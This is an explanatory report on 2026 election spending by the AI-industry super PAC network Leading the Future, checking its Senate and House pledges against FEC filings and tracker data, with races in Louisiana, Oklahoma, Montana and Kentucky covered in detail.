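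The FEC has penalised campaigns for hiding suppliers in this way. In one case, Louis "Woody" Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted paying a phone-bank company through a media firm because the phone-bank company was connected to the white supremacist David Duke. The media firm did none of the phone work and only passed on the money. In a later case, three FEC commissioners argued that a committee has to name a contractor only when the company it pays merely passes on the money in this way. Under that reading, the network's arrangement could be legal if Summit Ridge and Lantern hire and supervise the contractors themselves. Campaign Legal Center considers the reading wrong and has challenged the dismissal of the later case in court.

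Supplier names can expose coordination. If a super PAC and a candidate use the same consultant, the consultant could pass the campaign's plans to the super PAC, and the spending would no longer be independent. The names can also help identify an unknown group. When one bought $5 million of television ads in Michigan's Democratic Senate primary, online researchers noticed that its consulting firm also worked for a super PAC affiliated with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, according to The Intercept's *We Tracked the Front Groups Fueling the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

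One can only guess why Leading the Future's suppliers would want to stay hidden. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that they may fear public criticism for helping the AI industry. Consultants who normally work for one party may also not want its politicians to know that they work for a group supporting both parties.

Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's questions, but it had earlier told WIRED that its methods were legal. The FEC could settle the factual dispute by requiring the companies to show their contracts and payments, but in late October it didn't have enough commissioners to act on the complaint.

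### What the ads told voters

Most of the ads had little or nothing to do with AI. Before the March primary, American Mission ran a television ad that presented Gober as a "Trump conservative" who "knows how to win a fight". The closest it came to AI was mentioning his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China", The Texas Tribune reported. The group spent about $372,000 airing the ad, according to the tracking firm AdImpact, and about $747,000 on Gober altogether by late February. It accounted for nearly half of all ad spending for Gober in the primary, which he won.

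An ad for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, came slightly closer to the subject by promising that she would "promote and advance American innovation", but it also covered law enforcement and the cost of living. Wieder quotes an AI-funded ad that praised Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs", a message that almost any Democratic campaign could have used.

Public opinion gives the network a good reason to avoid mentioning AI. The Texas Tribune cited polls in which most voters were sceptical of AI and didn't want data centres in their communities. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had helped. A rival super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, commissioned that poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution. An ad about jobs or Trump can still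 serve the donors' purpose if it helps elect someone who agrees with them on AI. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that candidates notice who spends money on their races, even if voters don't.

The network was more willing to mention AI when it attacked Bores, whose work on the RAISE Act had made him known for AI regulation. Even then, its ads focused on his support from technology billionaires rather than arguing that the law was too strict. Those billionaires included Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. One ad included the line, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" Public First's ads praised Bores for writing the RAISE Act.

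FEC reports show how much American Mission reported spending on each race, so readers can check whether the group spent the $2 million it promised for the Senate. The reports don't include the wording of the ads that voters in Louisiana heard about Julia Letlow or that voters in Oklahoma heard about Kevin Hern.

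## The $2 million Senate pledge in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma

Leading the Future probably spent almost all of the $2 million it promised three Republican Senate candidates in May 2026, but more slowly than it said it would. By December, American Mission, its super PAC supporting Republicans, had reported spending about $1.17 million for Julia Letlow in Louisiana and $474,000 for Kevin Hern in Oklahoma. One tracker lists another $286,000 for Kurt Alme in Montana, which would bring the total to $1.93 million, but the evidence for Alme's share is mixed. Much of the money for Letlow and Hern came after they had already won their nominations.

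### The terms of the pledge

The pledge was a single sum for all three states. Fox News reported that the group planned to spend $1.5 million of it immediately, but did not give an amount for any one candidate or a date for the other $500,000. Fox introduced the money as an investment in upcoming primaries but said the $2 million was for "Senate races", which could include the general election, so it is unclear how long the spending would last.

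Trump had endorsed all three candidates, and none of them was running against a sitting senator in November. Senators serve six-year terms, so the winners could vote on AI bills until January 2033. The group also had reason not to assume Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and several Republican senators had been among the firmest critics of the 2025 attempt to override state AI laws. Zac Moffatt, who helps run the group, told Fox that it wanted to "cultivate a deep bench of pro-innovation leaders in Congress".

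American Mission has to report its election ads within two days, so the dates in its filings are a good guide to when voters saw the ads and whether "immediately" meant before the primaries.

### Louisiana: Julia Letlow

Of the three states, only Louisiana had a real contest for a nomination. Senator Bill Cassidy, a two-term Republican, had voted to convict Trump at the 2021 impeachment trial. He spent a year trying to keep Trump from targeting him, according to PBS's *U.S. Rep. Julia Letlow, endorsed by Trump, wins the GOP primary* (2026), but Trump endorsed Representative Julia Letlow. In the May 16 primary, Letlow won 45 percent of the vote, state treasurer John Fleming 28 percent and Cassidy 24 percent, as Ballotpedia's *Letlow and Fleming face off in Republican primary runoff for U.S. Senate* (2026) reported. Louisiana's new rules may have hurt Cassidy by preventing registered Democrats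 from voting for him in the first round.

Leading the Future announced its support for Letlow only after Cassidy had lost. Citation Needed counts $141,000 in direct contributions to Cassidy from Palantir, Oracle and Microsoft or their executives, and $34,000 to Letlow from eight technology companies or their executives, including Andreessen Horowitz. By waiting, the group avoided opposing a sitting senator who might have kept his seat and would then have had a vote on any AI bill.

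Both candidates in the June 27 runoff presented themselves as Trump's choice. Letlow had his endorsement, while Fleming pointed to his time as deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term and to his more conservative voting record in Congress, where he had been a founding member of the hard-right House Freedom Caucus. Republican senators Tim Sheehy, Katie Britt, Jim Banks, Bernie Moreno and Rick Scott quickly endorsed Letlow, according to Semafor's *Five Republican senators back Letlow in bid to sew up Louisiana runoff*.

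Letlow had large leads in the polls taken soon after the primary, but the race later seemed to tighten. The day before the vote, Ellis (2026), in *Louisiana Senate Runoff Tomorrow*, called the outcome uncertain. Carbon capture, in which companies trap carbon dioxide and store it underground, had become a major issue late in the campaign, and Fleming sharply criticized it. Letlow won by 57 percent to 43. Ellis (2026), in *Letlow Wins Louisiana Senate Runoff*, noted that the result was close to the early polls, so the late ones may have been wrong.

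American Mission's spending for Letlow began late in the runoff campaign. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an unsigned tracker that opposes AI money in politics, dates the group's first spending in Louisiana to June 17, about three weeks after the pledge and ten days before the runoff. Transformer gives the amount as $467,138. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists two more payments for airtime and other ad placements, $111,136 on June 18 and $88,913 on June 25. The three amounts total $667,187.

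Several outside groups besides American Mission helped Letlow. Koenig, a columnist critical of the state's governor, Jeff Landry, wrote that most of the mailers and television ads attacking Fleming came from outside Letlow's official campaign. Koenig's *Jeff Landry's Allies and the Dark Money Battle Over Louisiana's Senate Runoff* cites a Times-Picayune report that Landry allegedly raised money for two of the main groups attacking Fleming, one of them The Accountability Project. Fellowship PAC, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent $350,000 supporting Letlow, according to Citation Needed.

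By December, American Mission and Fellowship PAC had together spent $1,523,384 on Letlow. Subtracting Fellowship's $350,000 leaves about $1,173,000 for American Mission, which matches the rounded $1.2 million in Citation Needed's overview of the network's spending. American Mission must have spent about $506,000 of its total, or 43 percent, after the runoff, unless the trackers recorded some of the runoff spending late.

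Letlow hardly needed that money to get elected. Ellis wrote in June that winning the nomination "almost guarantees her entrance into the Senate", and Letlow won in November. The later spending makes more sense as a way for the group to keep its promise and stay on good terms with a future senator.

### Montana: Kurt Alme

Alme, then the US attorney for Montana, became the state's Republican favourite within a few minutes on March 4. Senator Steve Daines had registered to run for a third term but withdrew just before the 5 p.m. filing deadline. Legis1's *Montana 2026 Senate Race* (2026) reports that Daines withdrew at 4:52 and Alme registered three minutes later. By 5:00, both Daines and Trump had endorsed Alme. American Bridge 21st Century's *Kurt Alme's Installed Candidacy Undermines the Voices of Montana Voters* (2026) instead reports that Alme registered at 4:52 and Daines withdrew afterwards.

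American Bridge, which works to elect Democrats, accused Washington insiders of arranging the switch to keep other Republicans out. In either version, the timing strongly suggests some advance planning. Public Domain's *Super PAC With Ties To Anti-Federal Land Movement* also describes Alme as Daines's handpicked replacement and reports that a super PAC tied to Daines began running television and radio ads for Alme shortly afterwards.

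Alme still had two opponents in the Republican primary, Lee Calhoun and Charles Walking Child, but he had far more money than either. Citation Needed reported on June 8 that Alme had raised $1.18 million and that outside groups had spent another $850,000 supporting him. It listed no fundraising for either opponent. Alme won the primary on June 2, and AFP Action, a conservative super PAC, responded by announcing more ads for him.

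The general election looked harder. Seth Bodnar, an independent, had raised $2.11 million by early June, almost twice as much as Alme. The Democratic nominee, Alani Bankhead, had raised only $23,900, but outside groups had spent $3.24 million supporting her. Nearly all the advertising for Bankhead came from Progressive Vet PAC, which left the race after the primary, according to Explore Big Sky's *Mystery PAC that boosted Bankhead exits Senate race, leaving a financial void*. Some Democrats suspected the group had chosen Bankhead because it thought she was the candidate most likely to drop out before November. Other PACs placed $869,000 in ads for Alme or Bodnar over the summer.

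It is uncertain whether any of the AI money went to Alme. Citation Needed showed no AI super PAC spending in the race as of June 8 or October 23. But *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $286,000 from American Mission for Alme in an entry for June 19. The entry describes Alme as a new candidate for the group and distinguishes the Senate race from the one in Montana's 1st House district, where American Mission was supporting Aaron Flint.

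The $286,000 appears to have come from Flint's total. On May 25, the same tracker raised its figure for American Mission's support of Flint from $590,000 to $877,000, and Wieder also reported $877,000 in June. In October, Citation Needed's total for Flint was only $590,428, a drop of about $287,000, and the tracker had meanwhile added almost exactly that amount for Alme.

American Mission most likely reported ads for Alme under Flint's name in May and corrected the mistake in June. The dates fit, because the money first appeared within days of the pledge and about a week before Montana's primary. If this is right, Alme got his share before either of the other two candidates. But a corrected filing should have put Alme on Citation Needed's list by October. The June entry may instead be a tracking error, and American Mission may have spent nothing on Alme.

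### Oklahoma: Kevin Hern

The Oklahoma seat opened when Markwayne Mullin left the Senate to become Trump's secretary of homeland security. Hern, a former chair of the Republican Study Committee, a large group of House conservatives, gave up his House seat to run. He was already the frontrunner when Leading the Future announced its support, and he won the primary on June 16 without a runoff.

American Mission's first spending on Hern became public a week before that vote. The super PAC's June 10 report lists $118,636 for producing and placing ads and $101,980 for placing ads and sending text messages, all of which reached voters on June 9. These two items account for the form's entire running total of $220,617, so American Mission had spent nothing on Hern in that election before then. It had committed the money on June 5 and June 8, at least ten days after promising to spend most of the $2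 million immediately.

According to the same report, American Mission spent a larger sum, $330,085, for Barry Moore, whom the pledge didn't cover. He was in a Republican Senate runoff in Alabama.

American Mission spent another $252,901 on ads and text messages for Hern. Citation Needed dates this payment July 2 and assigns it to the general election, whereas Transformer lists it under the primary. If the July date is right, the money came more than two weeks too late to help Hern win the nomination, and American Mission spent more than half of its $473,518 for him after the primary. The total had not grown by October 8, according to Citation Needed.

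Other technology groups spent far more on Hern than American Mission did. Citation Needed gave these totals on July 23:

| Super PAC | Industry or aim | Spending for Hern |
|---|---|---|
| Defending Our Values | Stronger AI safeguards (Public First) | $808,341 |
| Defend American Jobs | Cryptocurrency (part of Fairshake) | $735,613 |
| American Mission | One federal AI law (Leading the Future) | $473,517 |
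| Fellowship PAC | Cryptocurrency | $300,000 |

American Mission accounted for about a fifth of the $2.3 million. The biggest spender was the Republican arm of Public First, Leading the Future's rival.

### Why both AI networks supported Hern

Public First's network backed Hern before Leading the Future did. Defending Our Values reported its spending for him on May 11 and 12, almost all of it on television ads, and Leading the Future announced its pledge at least eight days later. In New York's 12th district, by contrast, the two networks were spending millions against each other over Alex Bores.

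The networks also supported the same candidate for governor of Florida, Byron Donalds. Leading the Future announced in February that it would spend $5 million on Donalds, and Public First Action began spending for him in mid-July. Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026) describes Public First's spending as an effort to counteract its rival's influence. If Donalds won, he would then owe neither network more than the other.

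That explanation fits Oklahoma less well, because Public First supported Hern before Leading the Future made its pledge. Public First might have guessed that the pledge was coming, but it is more likely that Leading the Future was responding to Public First. Leading the Future had good reason to worry about a future senator whose largest supporter in the AI industry wanted stricter rules, and $474,000 was a small amount to spend to make sure that Hern also heard its views.

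A simpler explanation is that both networks wanted to be on good terms with a probable winner. Hern was a strong favourite before either spent anything, so neither risked much. This would also explain American Mission's July payment, which came when the nomination was no longer in doubt. Public First had done something similar in Nebraska, where Defending Our Values spent $251,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts, who won his primary in May.

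Hern's views on AI could also have been acceptable to both networks. Both want a federal AI law, and if a candidate supported one without saying how strict it should be or when it should override state laws, each network could hope he would back its version. However, the spending reports don't include the networks' reasons, and ads paid for by both are poor evidence of what Hern would do in the Senate.

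Whichever motive mattered most, neither network can claim Hern's nomination as a victory over the other, because Republican voters in Oklahoma were not choosing between the two networks' positions on AI.

### Comparing the spending with the pledge

The table below separates American Mission's spending before each candidate won the nomination from its spending afterwards. It lists the $286,000 for Alme as spent before the Montana primary, which is the more likely timing if American Mission spent the money at all.

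| Candidate | Before nomination | After nomination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julia Letlow | $667,000 | $506,000 | $1,173,000 |
| Kevin Hern | $221,000 | $253,000 | $474,000 |
| **Total without Alme** | **$888,000** | **$759,000** | **$1,647,000** |
| Kurt Alme (uncertain) | $286,000 | None found | $286,000 |
| **Total with Alme** | **$1,174,000** | **$759,000** | **$1,933,000** |

Leading the Future therefore spent either 82 percent or 97 percent of what it had promised, depending on whether the Alme money is real. If it is, the shortfall is about $67,000. The group could easily have spent that much on polling, research or consulting for these races, none of which counts as an independent expenditure. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, could also have paid for issue ads that don't appear in these totals.

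Without the Alme money, the shortfall is about $353,000. The most natural explanation is that the group decided Alme didn't need help, since he had no serious opponent in the primary. That decision would be odd, though, because a well-funded independent later ran in Montana's general election, while American Mission kept spending on Letlow, whose seat was close to certain.

The group still had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios. American Mission also kept spending on Senate candidates outside the pledge. Besides the $330,085 for Moore, it had reported spending $333,254 for Harriet Hageman in Wyoming by late July. American Mission and Building the Future, the network's committee on data centres, later spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham in South Carolina, according to Citation Needed, more than two and a half times the entire three-state pledge.

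Along with the Senate money, the group had promised $750,000 for two House candidates, one in California and one in Washington, and it spent more than that. By June 11, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* had recorded $260,000 in California and $564,000 in Washington, or $824,000 in all. The California money had appeared by May 25, which shows that American Mission could act quickly.

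American Mission came closer to keeping its promise to spend $2 million than its promise to spend $1.5 million immediately. By June 17, three to four weeks after the announcement, it had reported spending $688,000 on Letlow and Hern, or about $974,000 including Alme. By July 2, when all three candidates had won their nominations, the total was $1.14 million, or $1.43 million including Alme. Even including Alme, the group took about six weeks to approach $1.5 million. It had wanted its candidates "defined early", but voters in Oklahoma first saw its ads for Hern a week before the primary, and its spending on Letlow seems to have started less than two weeks before the runoff.

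## Kentucky: support for Andy Barr from primary to general election

Leading the Future had probably spent most of its Kentucky money by the time Axios reported that it would keep spending there. American Mission reported spending $676,368 to support Representative Andy Barr in the May 19 Republican Senate primary, about 90 percent of the $750,000 that the group had promised for the whole race. It is unclear whether the group spent the rest. Barr won the primary by almost 30 points and the general election by 12. He received far more help from cryptocurrency super PACs than from the AI industry's super PACs.

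### One candidate and a longer timetable

Barr was running to replace Mitch McConnell, the former Republican Senate leader, who was retiring after seven terms. Because no incumbent was running, the group could support a candidate in a contested primary without antagonizing a sitting senator. In Louisiana, it had to wait for the incumbent to lose before supporting a candidate.

The Kentucky commitment is easier to check than the $2 million pledge for Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma because all of it was for one candidate. Its timetable was also clearer. Axios described a single investment that had begun during the primary and would continue through the general election, but the group never said when it would finish spending in the other three states.

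### The Republican primary

Barr had represented the area around Lexington in the House since 2013. His main rival was Daniel Cameron, a former state attorney general who had been McConnell's legal counsel. Cameron lost the 2023 governor's election to the Democrat Andy Beshear, as Bloomberg Government's *Rep. Barr Declares 2026 Bid for McConnell’s Kentucky Senate Seat* (2025) noted. The third leading candidate was Nate Morris, a businessman backed by Elon Musk.

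Cameron led by wide margins in 2025 polls, but the race tightened in the spring. An Emerson College poll at the end of March had Barr at 28 percent, Cameron at 21 and Morris at 15, with 29 percent undecided. In April, the Republican firm UpONE Insights found Barr ahead of Cameron by one point.

Much of the advertising was about immigration. *Republican spending rises in Kentucky Senate race* (Everett, 2026) reported that in March, Keep America Great PAC, which supported Barr, put $750,000 into an ad attacking Morris and his company over immigration. Later that month, Axios (2026) reported that Win It Back, a super PAC aligned with the conservative Club for Growth, had spent nearly as much in under a week on an ad that called Barr "Amnesty Andy". Each ad cost about as much as Leading the Future promised for the entire race.

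Trump settled the contest on May 1 by asking Morris to drop out, offering him an unspecified ambassadorship, and then endorsing Barr. Morris also endorsed Barr, and by May 4 Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, had done the same, according to the Washington Examiner's *Thune and Scott follow Trump’s lead with endorsement of Andy Barr* (2026). The Associated Press's *Rep. Andy Barr gets coveted Trump endorsement in Kentucky Senate race* (2026) reported that all three candidates had wanted Trump's endorsement in a state where he won 64 percent of the vote in 2024.

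Public Opinion Strategies, another Republican firm, found Cameron ahead by 31 percent to 29 in mid-March. Its next poll, taken from May 3 to May 5, had Barr ahead by 43 percent to 24. Some of Barr's gain probably came from Morris's supporters, who no longer had a candidate.

On May 19 Barr won 60.5 percent of the vote and Cameron 30.8 percent. Nine minor candidates shared the rest.

### When American Mission spent its money

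American Mission's ads may have started shortly before or after Trump's endorsement. Transformer had recorded $181,282 in AI super PAC spending for Barr by May 8, a week after the endorsement, but gave no start date. The group took a risk if the ads began in April, when the candidates were almost tied, but by May it would have been backing a clear favourite.

In either case, American Mission spent most of the money later. Under the 24-hour reporting rule, any spending not counted by May 8 almost certainly went to ads that ran after the endorsement. By July 9, Citation Needed put the group's total at $676,368 and assigned all of it to the primary.

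| Part of the $750,000 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by May 8 | $181,282 | 24% |
| Reported after May 8, for the primary | $495,086 | 66% |
| Not reported by July 9 | $73,632 | 10% |

At least 73 percent of American Mission's reported spending therefore came after Trump endorsed Barr, and probably after Barr had opened a 19-point lead. This spending is unlikely to have decided the nomination.

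The figures also make the promise to continue until November look much smaller. Axios described the group as doubling down in Kentucky, but if American Mission spent the full $676,368 before the primary, only about $74,000 was left for the next five and a half months. The $3.5 million in the May announcements would then include a large sum the group had already spent. The one reason for doubt is that trackers sometimes disagree about which election a payment belongs to, as they did over the July payment for Kevin Hern in Oklahoma.

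American Mission had spent little or nothing more by July 23, when Citation Needed's *Kentucky* put technology super PACs' total spending in the race at $8.7 million. The crypto groups' spending and American Mission's primary spending add up to $8,696,506, so the rounded total leaves room for only about $53,000 more. American Mission could have spent the remaining $74,000 in the autumn, or used it for polling and consulting instead of ads.

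### What other groups spent

Cryptocurrency super PACs spent about eleven and a half times as much on Barr as American Mission did:

| Super PAC | Industry | Spending for Barr in the primary |
|---|---|---|
| Defend American Jobs and Fellowship PAC | Cryptocurrency | $7,798,735 |
| American Mission | AI | $676,368 |

Fairshake's Defend American Jobs provided most of the crypto money. The two crypto committees also spent $221,403 supporting Morris, according to Citation Needed, but that was less than 3 percent of what they spent on Barr.

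*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) counts Barr's primary among the competitive ones where the crypto industry backed the winner. "Competitive" seems right for the campaign as a whole, since Cameron was level with Barr as late as April. It is less accurate for the last two and a half weeks, when American Mission did most of its spending.

Barr also received $2,470,880 in what Citation Needed calls direct support from 13 cryptocurrency companies or their executives, including Crypto.com, Robinhood and Andreessen Horowitz. Federal law bars companies from giving to a candidate's campaign and limits what each executive can give, so the total probably includes gifts to other committees helping Barr. His own campaign had spent $9.6 million by the end of June.

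Andreessen Horowitz also funds both Leading the Future and Fairshake, so some of Leading the Future's largest donors already knew Barr as an ally on another issue.

Public First, the rival AI network, doesn't seem to have spent much in the race. All the AI money Transformer had recorded by May 8 came from groups it classed as "pro-innovation", and the July total leaves almost no room for spending by any other group. Leading the Future therefore had no rival's influence to offset in Kentucky, though it may have had some in Oklahoma.

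### Barr's record on technology and AI

Barr is much better known for his work on finance than on AI. He was a senior member of the House Financial Services Committee, which deals with banks, insurers and securities markets. The committee considers AI mainly when financial companies use it, for example to decide who gets a loan. The FRONTIER Act, the House preemption bill, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee instead.

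Barr supported two measures that the cryptocurrency industry wanted. One was the GENIUS Act, which created federal rules for stablecoins, digital currencies designed to hold a steady value. The other was the CLARITY Act, a bill on how the government should regulate cryptocurrency markets, according to Coin Insider's *Crypto PACs Spend $7.2M Across Five States*. Both measures would give a new industry national rules, which Leading the Future also wants for AI. But a member of Congress could favour national rules for digital currencies and still want states to regulate AI.

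Barr's most relevant vote came in May 2025, when he and almost every other House Republican voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill. The House version included the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate later removed. The vote shows that Barr was willing to accept a moratorium as part of a much larger tax and spending package, but it is poor evidence that he wanted one, because voting no would have meant opposing Trump's main piece of legislation.

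It is unclear where Barr stands on a national AI framework, including which state laws it should override and what it should require of developers. Barr for Senate's *President Donald Trump Endorses Andy Barr for U.S. Senate* reproduces Trump's list of what Barr would fight for in the Senate, which included lower taxes, fewer regulations, energy production, border security and gun rights, but not AI.

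Leading the Future was probably relying on Barr's general dislike of regulation and his record with the crypto industry. These made him a reasonable choice, and he seems fairly likely to support a federal AI law. But his record gives little indication of whether he would vote for a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws but also give the Commerce Secretary power to suspend an AI model.

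### The general election

Barr's Democratic opponent in November was Charles Booker, a former state representative who had also been the party's Senate nominee in 2022. Booker won his primary with 47 percent of the vote, ahead of Amy McGrath, who had lost to McConnell in 2020.

Just before the election, the Cook Political Report, Inside Elections and Sabato's Crystal Ball all gave the race their safest Republican rating. Decision Desk HQ gave it a slightly more cautious rating of likely Republican. By October 14, Barr's campaign had raised $12.5 million, more than six times Booker's $1.9 million.

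Barr won by 784,869 votes to 612,357, or 55.0 percent to 42.9 percent. ABC projected his victory on election night, and *Republican Andy Barr to fill Sen. Mitch McConnell’s seat* (Schramm, 2026) reported it at 8:42 p.m., less than two hours after the last polls closed.

The 12-point margin was comfortable but not especially strong for Kentucky. McConnell had won the seat by more than 19 points in 2020, and Barr's share of the vote was about nine points below Trump's in 2024. Booker beat Barr 50 percent to 48 in the House district Barr had represented for almost 14 years.

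A stronger Democratic year could have given the group a reason to spend more than it had promised. In late August, a poll by the Democratic firm Global Strategy Group showed Barr ahead by only nine points, 49 to 40. But Barr could pay for his own defence, and his campaign had spent $14.7 million by mid-October. If American Mission spent its last $74,000 on the general election, that was about half a percent of what Barr's campaign had spent.

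## The ten House Republicans endorsed in May

Leading the Future seems to have chosen most of the ten House Republicans it endorsed on May 22 for their influence over legislation, since few needed help getting elected. The ten included the majority leader, two committee chairs and the head of the party's House campaign. American Mission spent about $2.3 million on three of the ten, all for their Senate races. The other seven appear to have received an endorsement but no advertising. Much of their influence ends in January 2027, when Democrats take over the House.

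### The ten and their posts

| Member | Seat | Post in May 2026 | Bearing on AI legislation | Reported network spending | November result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Scalise | Louisiana 1st | House majority leader | Scheduled floor votes | None found | Kept his seat |
| Brett Guthrie | Kentucky 2nd | Chair, Energy and Commerce Committee | Ran the committee that received the FRONTIER Act | None found | Not confirmed |
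| Richard Hudson | North Carolina 9th | Chair, National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC) | Ran the party's House campaign; also sat on Energy and Commerce | None found | Lost |
| Julie Fedorchak | North Dakota, at large | Member, Energy and Commerce | Led a Republican working group on AI and energy | None found | Not confirmed |
| French Hill | Arkansas 2nd | Chair, Financial Services Committee | Ran the committee that deals with AI in banking and insurance | None found | Not confirmed |
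| Michael Baumgartner | Washington 5th | Member, Judiciary Committee | Sponsored a bill to pause state AI laws | None found | Not confirmed |
| Andy Barr | Kentucky 6th | Senior member, Financial Services | AI in banking and insurance | $676,368 (Senate race) | Won Senate seat |
| Kevin Hern | Oklahoma 1st | Chair, House Republican Policy Committee | Helped to shape the party's positions | $473,518 (Senate race) | Not confirmed |
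| Lance Gooden | Texas 5th | Member, Judiciary | Judiciary has a subcommittee on AI | None found | Not confirmed |
| Julia Letlow | Louisiana 5th | Member, Appropriations Committee | Agency budgets | About $1,173,000 (Senate race) | Won Senate seat |

Scalise's win is a safe inference from his run for Republican leader after the election. According to MPR News' *Rep. Jim Jordan of Ohio elected to lead House Republicans* (2026), that vote was among Republicans who will serve in the next Congress.

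### Why a post matters more than a close race

Leading the Future wants a particular law, and a handful of members can keep that law from reaching a vote. A super PAC that wants a larger Republican majority should instead focus on the closest districts.

When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to one or more committees. The committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and whether to schedule a markup, the session at which members amend the bill and vote on it. If the committee approves the bill, the majority leader decides when, or whether, it comes to the floor. Members can bypass the chair and the majority leader with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, a majority of the House. A chair can usually kill a bill alone by not acting on it, a power that ordinary members, with one vote each out of 435, don't have.

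In May 2025, the committee Guthrie chairs wrote the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into its part of the One Big Beautiful Bill and approved that part 30 to 24, along party lines. Hudson and Fedorchak voted for it. The moratorium then passed the House as part of the bill, without a separate vote. That autumn, Scalise tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

Hill's committee matters less for a general AI law, but it covers finance, one of the industries most likely to buy AI products. In 2025 Hill sponsored a bill that would let financial firms test AI products under relaxed rules. Ritchie Torres and Josh Gottheimer, two Democrats Leading the Future has also endorsed, cosponsored it.

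Hudson's main post, as chairman of the NRCC, gave him a different sort of influence. The NRCC recruits House candidates, raises money for them and decides which races the party will pay for. In March 2026 it published a first list of candidates for its "MAGA Majority" programme, including Jay Feely in Arizona and Paul LePage in Maine (NRCC, 2026). A chairman who thinks well of the AI industry might encourage such candidates to support a national framework, or at least not to campaign against data centres. This is a guess about why Hudson was useful to the group, and there is no public sign that he encouraged candidates to do either. The group could not legally plan its ads with him.

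The case for endorsing Fedorchak, Baumgartner and Gooden is weaker, since none of them chaired a full committee. Fedorchak was in her first term but had made AI's demand for electricity one of her main issues. Baumgartner had proposed a five-year pause on state AI laws in September 2025. Gooden's endorsement is the hardest to explain. He sat on the Judiciary Committee, which could claim jurisdiction over a preemption clause, but the group endorsed only some of that committee's Republicans.

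### What an endorsement does without money

The endorsements came too late to help several of the ten win a nomination. Texas, North Carolina and Arkansas had held their primaries on March 3, and Kentucky on May 19, so Gooden, Hudson, Hill, Guthrie and Barr had faced primary voters before the group announced its support. An endorsement from an AI super PAC was also unlikely to win many votes in November because the industry was so unpopular. If the endorsements were useful, it was probably because they influenced politicians.

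The endorsements may have served as a signal. The group had tens of millions of dollars and had promised to spend millions against Alex Bores in New York, so a member of Congress could reasonably want its endorsement, and a the possible challenger might have hesitated to run against someone who had it. Josh Vlasto had described the Democratic endorsements as part of a "broad coalition", which is direct evidence that the group wanted its endorsements to show breadth. That they deterred any challengers is an inference, and a shaky one for Republicans, because the network never reported spending money against a Republican.

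Endorsements can also reward members for what they have already done. Baumgartner is the clearest example among the ten, since his bill proposed almost exactly what the group wanted. Scalise and Guthrie had both worked to override state laws. The group's statement that best supports this reading was about Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who received money but was not on the list. The group told Fox News that its investment "reflects the importance of standing behind proven legislative champions". It is less clear what the group was rewarding in Letlow or Gooden.

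The third use, and probably the main one, was to build relationships. Zac Moffatt said in the same announcement that building a coalition "now is critical to our mission". An endorsement costs almost nothing and gives the group's staff a friendly reason to call a member's office. But it doesn't prove that a relationship exists, since Val Hoyle hadn't asked for hers. Meetings with the ten members or changes in their positions after May would be better evidence, but none has come to light.

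When Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, none of its four co-sponsors was among the ten. This is the only available test, and the result isn't encouraging for the group. It may be weak evidence of where Scalise and the chairs stand, since leaders often keep their names off a bill while members are still negotiating. It is stronger evidence for Fedorchak and Baumgartner, who had taken up AI policy themselves and could easily have signed on. They may have thought the bill regulated developers too heavily, in which case the group had endorsed members who wanted preemption without much of a federal framework.

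### The April slate

In April, the group had endorsed twelve House Republicans, also a mix of party leaders and committee members. Tom Emmer of Minnesota was the majority whip, who counts votes and persuades reluctant members to support the party's position. John Joyce of Pennsylvania was vice chair of Energy and Commerce and led its work on a federal privacy law, which raises the same question of whether to override state rules. Brian Jack of Georgia was less senior but had advised Trump.

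With the two slates, the group had endorsed allies at each stage a House bill has to pass. Guthrie and Joyce were on the committee most likely to write it, Scalise controlled the schedule, and Emmer would have had to find the votes. This seems unlikely to be a coincidence, although the group could have ended up with much the same list by endorsing prominent, business-friendly Republicans.

The candidates endorsed in April have fared better. On November 10, House Republicans chose Emmer as minority whip for the next Congress (Turton, 2026, *Speaker Johnson Congratulates New House GOP Leadership Team*). They also elected Jack to run the NRCC (The Citizen, 2026, *Congressman Brian Jack Elected Chairman of the National Republican Congressional Committee*). Jack will replace Hudson, whom the group also endorsed. Joyce won his race (White, *Election results*).

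### The House candidates who got money

The group endorsed powerful incumbents but spent its House money mostly on newcomers. In April it pledged $1.5 million to support Aaron Flint in Montana, Chris McGowan in Iowa and Jim Kingston in Georgia, all in contested Republican primaries. Fox News reported that Trump had endorsed Flint and McGowan but had not yet taken a side in Kingston's race, for the seat Representative Buddy Carter was leaving to run for the Senate. By late May the group had spent $1.1 million on Kingston and Houston Gaines, who was running in another safely Republican Georgia district, according to Axios.

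This division makes sense because an incumbent in a safe seat already has name recognition and donors, so another $300,000 of ads would change little. In an open primary, the same sum could introduce a candidate to voters who don't know any of the contenders. The winner might then hold the seat for decades and would know who had helped in the first race.

The May pledge of $750,000 for two House primaries covered one candidate of each kind:

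| Candidate | District | Type of race | Reported spending by June 11 | November result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte | California 23rd | Incumbent seeking reelection | $260,000 | Not confirmed |
| Amanda McKinney | Washington 4th | Open seat | $564,000 | Ahead with 54% on November 5 |

The group spent $824,000, about 10 percent more than it had promised, and more than two-thirds of that went to the open seat. These figures come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* and predate Washington's primary by almost eight weeks, so the final sum for McKinney could be higher.

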